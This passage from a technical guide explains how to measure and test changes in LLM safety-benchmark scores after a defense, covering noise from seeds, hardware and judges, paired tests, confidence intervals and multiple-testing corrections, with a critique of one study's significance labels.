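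The variation was concentrated in certain topics. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyright, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

An average score varies much less than these figures suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In CrossRiskEval, the misuse score of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across five seeds.

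### Hardware, serving and the judge

Greedy decoding can give different responses to the same request, although in principle it should always give the same one. Larsen ran it five times per request, and all five responses were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

He attributes this to rounding in graphics processors, although he did not test that explanation separately. When a processor adds many numbers with limited precision, the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can depend on how the server batches requests. A tiny difference can change which token is most probable, and the two texts then diverge.

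The label also changed between greedy (temperature 0) runs, for 5.1% of requests with Llama and 9.2% with Qwen 2.5. Some of these changes came from the judge, a Claude model running at its default temperature, which sometimes gave different labels to identical text. Of the 154 Qwen requests with five identical responses, 9 received mixed labels, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes came from the judge alone. For Llama, only 1 of 643 such requests received mixed labels.

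Repeated runs include this random noise if the judge labels each response afresh. They do not reveal differences between judges' standards, which affect every run equally and would not shrink with more seeds. In Larsen's study, two judges labeled the same 35,005 responses, and one classified 5.6% as compliance while the other classified 8.3% (calculated from his counts).

An evaluator should run the base and defended models on the same hardware and software, preferably alternating between the two models. Otherwise a difference between servers could look like an effect of the defense.

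### Repeating the prompts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a way to separate variation between prompts from variation between answers. He treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger population, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of his paper, calls a "question universe". The score on prompt *i* is

*sᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *εᵢ*,

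where *xᵢ* is the average score the model would get if it answered that prompt an unlimited number of times, and *εᵢ* is the random difference between one answer and that average. Let Var(*x*) be the variance of the averages across prompts, and let *σ*² be the variance of the noise within a prompt, averaged over all prompts. With *n* prompts and *K* answers to each, the variance of the overall score is

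variance = [Var(*x*) + *σ*²/*K*] / *n*.

More prompts reduce both terms, but more answers per prompt reduce only the second.

Take an invented model that always refuses 60% of harmful prompts, never refuses 20%, and refuses the remaining 20% half of the time. Its failure rate is 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.30. The two components are:

- Var(*x*) = 0.20 × 1² + 0.20 × 0.5² − 0.30² = 0.16
- *σ*² = 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, because only the last group of prompts produces varying answers

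The table gives the standard error for 200 prompts. The last column uses Miller's example, in which the probability of scoring 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, so Var(*x*) is 1/12 and *σ*² is 1/6.

| Answers per prompt | Total responses | Standard error, invented model (points) | Standard error, Miller's example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.24 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.04 | 2.89 |
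| 5 | 1,000 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 2.85 | 2.14 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.83 | 2.04 |

In Miller's example, extra answers can remove up to two-thirds of the variance. For the invented model they can remove only 24%, because most of the variance comes from differences between prompts. Going from 5 answers per prompt to 20 requires 3,000 more responses and barely changes the standard error. If the evaluator instead collected one response to each of 1,000 different prompts, the standard error would be 1.45 points, half the standard error from five answers to each of 200 prompts.

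Refusal tests probably resemble the invented model more than Miller's example. In Larsen's data, 72% to 82% of prompts received the same label in all 20 responses, so a minority of prompts produced most of the noise.

A common mistake is to treat the five answers to each of 200 prompts as 1,000 independent results. This also gives a standard error of 1.45 points, but the figure is wrong here because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. The evaluator should first average the answers to each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

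If the claim concerns only these 200 prompts, Var(*x*) drops out of the formula, and with five answers per prompt the standard error is √(0.05/1,000), or 0.71 points. That is about four times too small for a claim about prompts of this kind in general.

The same reasoning applies to a comparison of two models. On each prompt, the evaluator subtracts the base model's score from the defended model's score. The variance of the average difference is

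variance = [*ω*² + (*σ*²_base + *σ*²_defended)/*K*] / *n*,

where *ω*² measures how much the true effect of the defense differs from prompt to prompt. If the defense changes behavior by a similar amount on every prompt, *ω*² is small even when some prompts are much harder than others. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models on popular tests.

#### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

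Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove *σ*², unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. If each question in his example with evenly spread probabilities has a one-token answer, true or false, temperature 0 changes every probability above 0.5 to 1 and every probability below 0.5 to 0. This removes the noise but raises Var(*x*) from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer before the change. Sampling more answers per prompt can no longer reduce this variance.

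The average score can also change. If the original probabilities range from 1/3 to 1, the average is 2/3, but at temperature 0 it becomes 3/4. For questions with one-token answers, Miller recommends using the model's probability for the correct token as the score, which removes the noise without changing the temperature.

#### Prompts from different collections

The formulas assume that prompts are drawn at random, but benchmark developers choose or write them. The standard error therefore applies to prompts like those in the benchmark, which may differ from harmful requests in general.

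In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, then tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 and 500 from two parts of BeaverTails, and 200 from XSTest. They found that conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or judge. More prompts from a single benchmark would have narrowed the confidence interval without revealing the disagreement between benchmarks. Evaluators making claims about harmful requests in general should use several benchmarks and report the result for each.

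### Groups of related prompts

Prompts often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one request in several translations. The answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, so ten related prompts contain less information than ten unrelated ones. The clustered standard error adjusts for this:

clustered standard error = √[ SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) ].

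Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts *i* and *j* in the same group. The products in the sum roughly cancel when the scores in a group are unrelated, but they are mostly positive when the scores tend to lie on the same side of the average, which makes the standard error larger. If all the scores in each group are identical, each group counts as a single observation.

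Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

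With a ratio of 3.05, the 9,622 questions in DROP give about as much precision as 1,030 unrelated questions would. The small adjustment for RACE-H shows that the effect of grouping depends on how strongly the scores agree within a group, as well as on the size of the groups.

The privacy leakage metric in CrossRiskEval uses four prompt templates per person, such as "the email address of [name] is". If a model has memorized a person's address, several templates may succeed, so attempts on the same person are not independent. In an invented test with 100 people, four templates each and a success rate of 50%, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points if all 400 attempts were independent. If the correlation between attempts on the same person is 0.6, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, and the standard error rises to 4.2 points.

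To compare a base and a defended model, the evaluator applies the clustered formula to the differences between them on each prompt. The right groups depend on what could change in another draw. SORRY-Bench has 44 risk categories with ten prompts in each. If a claim covers only those 44 categories, every new draw would include all of them, so clustering by category is unnecessary. If the claim extends to other kinds of risk, the categories are a sample and should be the groups.

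### Repeating the training

Training also involves chance. A training run's seed can determine the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added parameters. Two runs of the same defense on the same base model with different seeds therefore produce different checkpoints, which may have different side effects.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on versions of two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. For each combination of model and dataset, they ran the training five times with different seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data). The score was the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe instructions that the model fulfilled.

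In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs scored from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the seed differed, a gap of about 40 instructions. Some of this gap is generation noise, because the evaluators sampled the answers at temperature 0.7. But scores also differed between training runs at temperature 0, where generation noise is much smaller.

Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially for every combination of model and dataset, so a single training run would have shown the direction of this effect but given a poor estimate of its size. For smaller effects, a single run could also have led to the wrong conclusion. A higher generation temperature raised the average score for the Llama models, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that researchers with only one run might have concluded otherwise.

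Fraser and colleagues also tested the same checkpoints five times without retraining them, and the scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the base models. In CrossRiskEval's misuse comparison for NPO, the standard deviation was also higher after the defense (2.2 points) than before it (0.8 points). A defended model may therefore need more seeds than its base model.

These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, and defenses such as unlearning or model editing may vary more or less from run to run. In either case, if the standard deviation between training runs is *τ*, then *R* runs contribute *τ*²/*R* to the variance of the estimated effect. With a *τ* of 3 points and one run, the standard error of the estimated effect cannot fall below 3 points, however many prompts and seeds the evaluator uses. With five runs, this minimum falls to 1.3 points.

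An evaluator can't estimate *τ* from a single run. With several runs, the evaluator should calculate one score per run and treat each run as one observation. The base model doesn't need retraining if it is a fixed public checkpoint.

### What the five runs in CrossRiskEval measure

Meng, Cong and colleagues ran each model five times, changing only the seed, so a result they label "significant" supports the claim that two checkpoints differ on these prompts.

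For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the misuse metric has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across runs, so the average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The misuse prompts come from the 939 in Do-Not-Answer. Even if the metric used all of them, the standard error when generalizing to similar prompts would be at least 1.4 points, about four times as large (own arithmetic).

The rise of 13.1 points after NPO would probably survive this adjustment. Even with only 200 prompts, one answer to each and no benefit from giving both models the same prompts, it would be 2.7 standard errors from zero. Small changes are less likely to survive. NPO lowered the bias recognition score of Gemma-2-2B-it from 0.424 to 0.414, which the study labels a Synergy. The base model's score did not vary over the five runs, and the defended model's standard deviation was 0.1 points. If the metric used 1,000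 questions, the choice of questions would give each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, although part of that would cancel in the comparison because both models answer the same questions.

#### Standard deviations of zero

Some models gave the same score in every run. Safe Unlearning raised the bias agreement score of a Mistral model from 0.191 to 0.488, and the reported standard deviation is 0.000 for both. The paired t-test divides by the standard error, which is then zero or too small to appear in three decimals, so the t-statistic is undefined or very large.

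The rise of 29.7 points is real for those prompts, and no significance test is needed to establish it. But five identical runs contain no more information than one, so repeating the run doesn't show whether the rise would hold for other prompts. An evaluator could measure that uncertainty from the differences on individual prompts.

Among the 84 comparisons for models released by others, at least 19 have a printed standard deviation of 0.000 for both models, and the score changed in 13 of these (own count). Some of the changes are small, such as the drop in Beaver-7B's privacy leakage score from 0.516 to 0.500, which the study labels a Synergy. Without generation noise, any difference counts as significant, however small.

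The likely explanation is greedy decoding. Meng, Cong and colleagues used each base model's default generation settings unless a benchmark specified others, and some of those settings may have been greedy. Greedy decoding does not easily explain DAMA-7B's results, however. Its base model, Llama-2-7b, used the same settings, yet Llama-2-7b's scores varied on misuse, exaggerated safety and all three privacy metrics, with standard deviations of up to 3.9 points. DAMA-7B's standard deviations were 0.000 on all five. The editing may have made its answers almost deterministic, or the runs may have differed in some unreported way.

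The toxicity figures are odd in a different way, because for 16 of the 18 models in the same group, the printed standard deviation is 3.0% of the mean, to within rounding (own calculation). A standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third, so sixteen such estimates would be very unlikely to give the same percentage, even if the true percentage were identical for every model. Until the individual run scores are available, readers should not rely on significance tests for toxicity in this group.

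#### One training run per defended model

Meng, Cong and colleagues don't report repeating any training, so each of their 18 defended models appears to come from a single run. Any claim about a defense method therefore depends on whether its effect recurs across the three base models. DPO lowered bias agreement on all three, by 61%, 20% and 20%. NPO lowered it by 23% on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct but raised it by 5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 13% on Gemma-2-2B-it.

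The reversal for NPO could reflect a real difference between the base models or chance variation between training runs, and one run per model is not enough to tell which. Agreement across three models is useful but fairly weak evidence by itself, because all three would agree a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely.

### Matching the repetition to the claim

| Claim | What to repeat | Where the standard error should come from |
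|---|---|---|
| These two checkpoints differ on these prompts | Generation with several seeds, with the judge labeling each response afresh | Variation between answers to the same prompt |
| They differ on prompts of this kind | Prompts, with extra answers to each only if generation noise is large | Variation in the differences between prompts, or between groups if the prompts are related |
| They differ on harmful requests in general | Collections of prompts from different sources | Variation between collections |
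| The difference will hold in a deployed service | Runs on the hardware and software of that service | Variation between runs on that system |
| The difference does not depend on one judge | Labeling of the same responses by other judges, including people | Variation between judges |
| Training this base model with this defense has this effect | Training with different seeds | Variation between training runs |
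| This defense method has this effect | Training runs on several base models | Variation between base models, with repeated runs to separate it from training noise |

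## Testing one change

All the main tests that compare a base model with its defended version use pairs of scores. A pair can be one run of each model with the same seed, or one answer from each model to the same prompt. The evaluator subtracts the base score from the defended score to get a difference, *D*, which is positive when the risk has risen. If the defense has no effect, positive and negative differences should roughly cancel over the *n* pairs, and each test measures how far they are from canceling.

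Pairs matched by seed support a claim about the prompts at hand, and pairs matched by prompt support one about prompts of that kind.

### The paired t-test

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

*t* = *D̄* / (*s*_D / √*n*),

where *D̄* is the average difference and *s*_D is the standard deviation of the differences. The evaluator then compares *t* with the t distribution for *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has wider tails than the normal distribution, because *s*_D is only an estimate. With five pairs, *t* must be above 2.776 or below −2.776 for p to be under 0.05. With a very large number of pairs, the limit is 1.96.

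The test assumes that the pairs are independent and that their differences follow a normal distribution. Normality matters little with hundreds of prompts because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent differences is close to normal even when the differences themselves are not. It matters much more with five seeds, and five values are too few to check whether the differences are normal.

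For yes-or-no verdicts, each *D* is −1, 0 or +1, and the test still works if there are enough prompts. With several answers per prompt, *D* is the difference between the two models' average scores on that prompt.

### Two tests without the normal assumption

The sign-flip permutation test is based on the idea that, if the defense has no effect, the labels "base" and "defended" are interchangeable within each pair. Swapping them changes the sign of *D*. The test has four steps:

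1. Calculate the average difference.
2. Give every difference a plus or minus sign at random and calculate the average again.
3. Repeat this for every possible combination of signs, or for about 10,000 random combinations if there are too many.
4. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one. With random combinations, the evaluator counts the real one as well, so that p is never exactly zero.

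The Wilcoxon signed-rank test applies the same idea to ranks. The evaluator drops any differences of zero, ranks the rest by absolute value, and adds up the ranks of the positive differences. A total far above or below half the sum of all the ranks is evidence of a change. Both tests assume that the pairs are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, a difference of +*x* is as likely as one of −*x*.

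As an invented example, suppose an evaluator measures toxicity on eight prompts and finds differences of −0.01, −0.02, +0.03, +0.04, +0.05, +0.08, +0.11 and +0.60. The negative differences rank 1 and 2 by absolute size. Of the 256 possible combinations of signs, 10 are at least as lopsided, so the Wilcoxon p-value is 10/256, or 0.039. The sign-flip test happens to give the same result. The t-test gives about 0.17, because the one large difference inflates the standard deviation more than it raises the average.

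Ranks reduce the influence of extreme values, which can be a drawback in safety work. If a defense lowers toxicity by 0.01 on 90 prompts and raises it by 0.50 on the other 10, the average rises by 0.041, but the Wilcoxon test indicates a significant decrease. The sign-flip test uses the average itself, so it is better when rare, severe responses matter.

### The limit with five pairs

With five pairs, the differences can have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. The evidence is strongest when all five are positive or all five are negative, which accounts for two of the 32. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, for both the sign-flip and the Wilcoxon test, so neither can reach significance at 0.05, however large the change.

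| Pairs | Combinations of signs | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0020 |

The t-test has no such limit. Five invented differences of 1.9, 2.4, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.2 percentage points have an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.90, so *t* is 7.4 and p is 0.002. The additional evidence comes from assuming that the differences are normally distributed. Under that assumption, five values this close together would very rarely average as far from zero as 3.0 if the true average were zero.

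Meng, Cong and colleagues used five seeds for every comparison in CrossRiskEval, so none of their significant results would have been significant with either of the other tests. The results could still be right, because each run score is an average over many responses and should be close to normally distributed if the responses vary independently. The assumption of normality is weakest for metrics with very few failures, such as bias query, where a run may contain one unrefused response or none.

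A sixth seed would have made a p-value below 0.05 possible, though the stricter thresholds for many tests would require more seeds. One could also ignore the pairing and shuffle all ten scores between the two models. Ten scores can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. This test is valid only if sharing a seed does not make the two scores in a pair more alike.

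### McNemar's test for yes-or-no verdicts

When a judge gives each model one verdict per prompt, only the discordant prompts (those where the two models' verdicts differ) show a change. McNemar's test compares the number of prompts where the verdict got worse, *u*, with the number where it got better, *v*. Under the null hypothesis, the verdict on a discordant prompt is equally likely to get worse or better.

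The exact version calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as *u* to *v* in *u* + *v* coin tosses. The approximate version is

*z* = (*u* − *v*) / √(*u* + *v*),

which the evaluator compares with the normal distribution. The test assumes that the prompts are independent of each other, but it needs no assumption about how difficult they are.

The earlier example of a confidence interval for a ratio had 200 prompts:

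| | Defended model refuses | Defended model fails to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Base model refuses | 135 | 25 |
| Base model fails to refuse | 5 | 35 |

Here *u* is 25 and *v* is 5, so *z* = 20/√30 = 3.65 and p is about 0.0003. The exact version gives the same value to four decimals. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and compared failure rates of 20% and 30% as independent samples, p would be 0.02.

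The p-value should come with an interval for the change. The standard error of the difference in rates is

√[ *u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²/*n* ] / *n*,

which is 2.6 percentage points here. The failure rate rose by 10 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 15.2.

The exact version is the same as a sign-flip test on the verdicts, since prompts with a difference of zero don't affect the result. It doesn't suit data with several answers per prompt, for which the alternatives are the sign-flip test or the t-test on each prompt's average.

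### The bootstrap over prompts or groups

The bootstrap used earlier to find an interval for a ratio also works for a difference. The evaluator records the average difference in each resample, and the middle 95% of these averages form a percentile interval. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator can call the change significant at the 0.05 level.

When prompts are related, the evaluator resamples whole groups, such as all the email-leakage prompts about one person. The sign-flip test can also handle groups, by giving every difference in a group the same random sign. Both methods treat the groups as independent, and the number of groups limits the precision.

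Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, where the standard-error formula is enough, but accepts it for complicated estimates or sampling schemes. The bootstrap therefore suits privacy agreement, whose score depends on a correlation rather than an average over prompts.

The bootstrap works poorly with only a handful of seeds. Suppose there are five. If all five differences have the same sign, every resample's average has that sign too, so the interval excludes zero. When a defense has no effect and the differences are symmetric around zero, this happens 6.25% of the time, so the false-positive rate is at least 6.25% instead of the intended 5%.

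### How much the pairing of seeds contributes

Safe Unlearning, a safety defense, raised the privacy leakage score of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 0.1996 to 0.2255. Meng, Cong and colleagues label this rise a Conflict. The rise of 0.0259 is smaller than both standard deviations over five runs, 0.0486 and 0.0377.

If the ten runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √[(0.0486² + 0.0377²)/5] = 0.0275, giving *t* = 0.94 and a p-value of about 0.37. The reported significance must therefore come from the pairing, which reduces the standard error only if the two scores tend to rise and fall together across seeds.

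The published means and standard deviations are enough to work out how closely the scores must move together. Miller gives the relevant identity for questions, and it applies equally to runs. With *r* as the correlation between the matched scores and *s*_base and *s*_defended as the two standard deviations, the variance of the differences is

*s*_D² = *s*_base² + *s*_defended² − 2*r* × *s*_base × *s*_defended.

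The rest is the study's significance rule worked backward (own calculation):

1. For p to be below 0.05 with five pairs, 0.0259/(*s*_D/√5) must be greater than 2.776.
2. So *s*_D² must be less than 5 × (0.0259/2.776)² = 0.000435.
3. The sum of the two variances is 0.003783, and 2 × 0.0486 × 0.0377 is 0.003664.
4. So *r* must be greater than (0.003783 − 0.000435)/0.003664 = 0.91.

This assumes that the printed standard deviations use the usual divisor of *n* − 1. If they use *n*, the correlation must be greater than 0.94.

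#### When a shared seed could produce such a correlation

With a shared seed, both models sample their tokens using the same sequence of random numbers. If their probabilities are almost identical, they will usually produce the same tokens. But after the first token that differs, each model is continuing a different text, so the remaining random numbers apply to different choices. Sharing a seed therefore has the most effect when answers are short and the defense has hardly changed the model on those prompts.

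Email addresses are short, which could plausibly cause some correlation, but it is much harder to believe that this would cause a correlation of 0.91. A run score averages many attempts, so the two models would have to succeed and fail together on most of the attempts whose outcome is uncertain.

A high correlation would be easier to explain if the seed also changed something that affects many prompts at once. The leakage prompts include real pairs of names and addresses as examples. If each seed selected different examples, some selections might help both models and others might help neither. Meng, Cong and colleagues state that the two models in a pair received identical prompts, but they don't say whether the prompts changed from one pair of models to the next.

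The large standard deviations suggest that something like this happened. For Gemma-2-2B-it, the baseline leakage score is 0.5196 with a standard deviation of 0.2562. If the attempts were independent, the standard deviation would be at most √(0.5196 × 0.4804/*n*), where *n* is the number of attempts. A value of 0.2562 would require about four attempts, far fewer than any realistic test would use (own calculation). An estimate from five runs is imprecise, but independent randomness in each answer still can't plausibly explain so much variation.

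#### Checking other labels from the printed figures

Since a correlation must lie between −1 and 1, the means and standard deviations set limits on *t* even when the individual run scores are unavailable. The size of *t* must lie between

|change| × √*n* / (*s*_base + *s*_defended) and |change| × √*n* / |*s*_base − *s*_defended|.

For the rise in misuse after NPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the lower limit is 9.8, so the change is significant whatever the correlation. The results for privacy leakage are less secure. The table shows four that the study labels significant (own calculations):

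| Defense and base model | Score, base → defended | Standard deviations | *t* if runs are independent | Largest possible *t* | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1996 → 0.2255 | 0.0486, 0.0377 | 0.94 | 5.3 | 0.91 |
| Safe Unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4294 → 0.4455 | 0.0568, 0.0591 | 0.44 | 15.7 | 0.98 |
| DPO, Gemma-2-2B | 0.5196 → 0.3686 | 0.2562, 0.1105 | 1.21 | 2.3 | Impossible |
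| Unbias, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4294 → 0.3897 | 0.0568, 0.0965 | 0.79 | 2.2 | Impossible |

(The *t* values ignore the direction of the change.)

In the last two rows, *t* would be below 2.776 even if the paired scores were perfectly correlated, so the labels cannot come from a paired t-test on five scores with these means and standard deviations. The printed standard deviations may measure something other than variation between the five runs, the test may have used different data, or the labels may be wrong. The individual run scores would show which explanation is right. Until they are available, the significance labels for privacy leakage deserve little weight, although the direction of the changes may still be right.

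Pairing also slightly reduces a test's power when matched runs aren't correlated. An unpaired test on ten independent scores, five per group, has eight degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.306, while a paired test on five pairs has four degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.776. An evaluator who expects no correlation between matched runs should plan an unpaired test before looking at the scores.

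### Significant over seeds, uncertain over prompts

Bias recognition measures how often a model fails to tell a stereotype from its opposite. NPO raised this score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.5900, with a standard deviation of 0.0000, to 0.5990, with a standard deviation of 0.0013. Because the base score did not vary, the standard deviation of the differences is also 0.0013, however the runs are paired. The t-statistic is

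0.0090 / (0.0013/√5) = 15.5,

and p is about 0.0001. The rise is only 0.9 percentage points, and Meng, Cong and colleagues describe it as a "weak conflict".

The p-value is small because the models give nearly the same answers every time. To estimate whether the rise would hold for other questions, an evaluator needs to know how many individual answers changed. The paper reports only averages, so suppose that the test had 1,000 questions, and that the defended model did worse on 60 and better on 51. The net change is 9 questions, which matches the rise of 0.9 points. McNemar's test gives

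*z* = (60 − 51)/√111 = 0.85,

and p is about 0.4 (0.39 from the formula and 0.45 from the exact version). The 95% interval for the change runs from −1.2 to +3.0 points.

Both p-values can be right. On a rerun of the same questions, the defended model would almost certainly have a higher error rate again. But the 111 changed answers split almost evenly, so the error rate could easily fall on another 1,000 questions of the same kind.

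The result depends on the number of discordant questions as well as the net change. If only 17 answers had changed, 13 for the worse and 4 for the better, the net change would still be 9 but the exact p-value would be 0.049. Both cases produce the same average scores, so an evaluator should publish the verdicts for each prompt or at least the two discordant counts.

A study like CrossRiskEval could run the second test on the responses it already has, provided that the prompts stayed the same across seeds. Averaging each model's five answers to each prompt and testing the differences across prompts would support a broader claim than the t-test over seeds.

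### Normal approximations on small test sets

Many of the intervals above are an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a method that relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should avoid this method when they have fewer than a few hundred prompts. They are concerned about coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

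They measured coverage on simulated test results, where the true value is known. In each experiment they drew 100 values for a model's true success rate. For each value they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which gave 80,000 sets in total. They calculated intervals for every set by several methods and repeated the procedure with five seeds.

For a single model and 100 independent questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. The percentile bootstrap's coverage was also below its target. Coverage improved with more questions, which fits the authors' view that the normal method is adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

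The problem is worst when failures are very rare or very common. If a model refuses all 20 harmful requests, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty. Safety tests often measure failure rates as low as 2%. At that rate, even a test with 100 prompts has a 13% chance of showing no failures, so the interval misses the true rate at least 13% of the time (own calculation).

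For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that would be compatible with the observed one, using the standard error that the true rate would imply:

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96. For 0 failures in 20 prompts it gives 0% to 16.1%.

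The other alternative is a Bayesian interval. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate as equally plausible, then after *x* failures in *n* prompts the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *x* and 1 + *n* − *x*. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution, here 0.1% to 16.1%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside it.

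#### Comparing two models

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models. When the models answered separate sets of questions, and the sets were small, the normal interval for the difference contained the true difference far less often than it should. Intervals based on Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two proportions through their odds ratio, were too wide. With 10 questions, 17% of them were infinitely wide, and with 100 questions, 1.9% were.

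For two models that answer the same questions, the authors recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing:

1. Draw 10,000 combinations of a success rate for each model and a correlation between the two models' results.
2. For each combination, calculate the probability of the observed counts: both models right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong.
3. Draw again from the 10,000 combinations, choosing each in proportion to that probability.
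4. Take the middle 95% of the differences between the two success rates.

In the main simulations, the normal and bootstrap intervals for paired results fell well short of their target coverage on small sets, while the Bayesian interval did much better. In a further simulation where the two true rates were equal, however, the normal interval had about the same coverage as the Bayesian one. Equal rates are the null hypothesis in a significance test, so an interval that excludes zero in that case is a false positive. The normal method was therefore no worse than the Bayesian one at avoiding false positives. Its weakness appeared when the rates differed and the evaluator wanted to estimate the size of the difference.

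Correct coverage was harder to get when the questions were grouped. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group achieved it at every set size. The ordinary standard error and the clustered one that Miller recommends both gave incorrect coverage on small sets.

#### Objections to the alternatives

Bowyer and colleagues only partly disagree with Miller. His argument for the normal method assumes many questions, and they accept that the method is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and do no worse on large sets. The claim about ease is fair for the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software, but less so for the paired Bayesian interval, which they rate as moderately difficult.

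Another objection is that Bayesian results depend on the prior. The main simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method because they draw the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Further simulations therefore drew the rates from other distributions, including one where models nearly always do well. For a single model, the Bayesian intervals became too wide on small sets, but this problem shrank quickly with more data. Across the different settings, their coverage was generally at least as high as that of the normal intervals.

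Computing time is a minor concern, since the slowest Bayesian calculation took 200 milliseconds. In a defense evaluation, the advice matters most for small prompt sets, such as the 95 stereotype prompts in Do-Not-Answer, and for large benchmarks split into many small categories.

### Choosing a test

The evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results, because running several tests and reporting the smallest p-value produces extra false positives. The choice depends mainly on the form of the scores and what counts as an independent pair.

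| Data | Suitable test | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no verdict per model on each prompt | McNemar's exact test | Add an interval for the change, preferably Bayesian if there are fewer than a few hundred prompts |
| One graded score per model on each prompt | Paired t-test with hundreds of prompts, sign-flip test with fewer | The Wilcoxon test can miss a rise that comes from a few severe responses |
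| Several answers per prompt | Average the answers to each prompt, then treat the averages as graded scores | Do not count each answer as a separate pair |
| Related prompts | Sign-flip test or bootstrap over whole groups | Results are unreliable with few groups, however many prompts each contains |
| A ratio, correlation or other score that is not a simple average | Bootstrap over prompts | Intervals tend to be too narrow on small sets |
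| Different prompts for each model | Unpaired comparison of the two rates or averages | On small sets, use a Bayesian interval for the difference between rates |
| Runs matched by seed | Paired t-test, or sign-flip test with at least six pairs | The result applies only to what varied between the runs, so publish every run score |

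## Correcting for many tests at once

With a threshold of 0.05, a valid test gives a significant result 5% of the time when the defense has no effect. The chance of at least one false positive grows as an evaluator tests more risk metrics. If an evaluator runs six independent tests and none of the risks has changed, the probability that all six are non-significant is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%.

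| Tests, with no real effects | Chance of at least one false positive, if independent | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 60 | 95% | 3 |
| 166 | 99.98% | 8.3 |

The expected number of false positives is the number of tests times 0.05. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of automatic edits to prompts, uses this calculation to show that 60 tests would give about three false positives. When the tests share data, the expected number stays the same, but the chance of at least one false positive changes. False positives then tend to occur together, so one evaluation may have none and another several.

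### Two error rates

A family of tests is a set of tests over which the evaluator controls errors together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant:

false discovery rate = average of (*V* / *R*),

where *V* is the number of false positives and *R* the number of significant results. The ratio counts as zero when nothing is significant.

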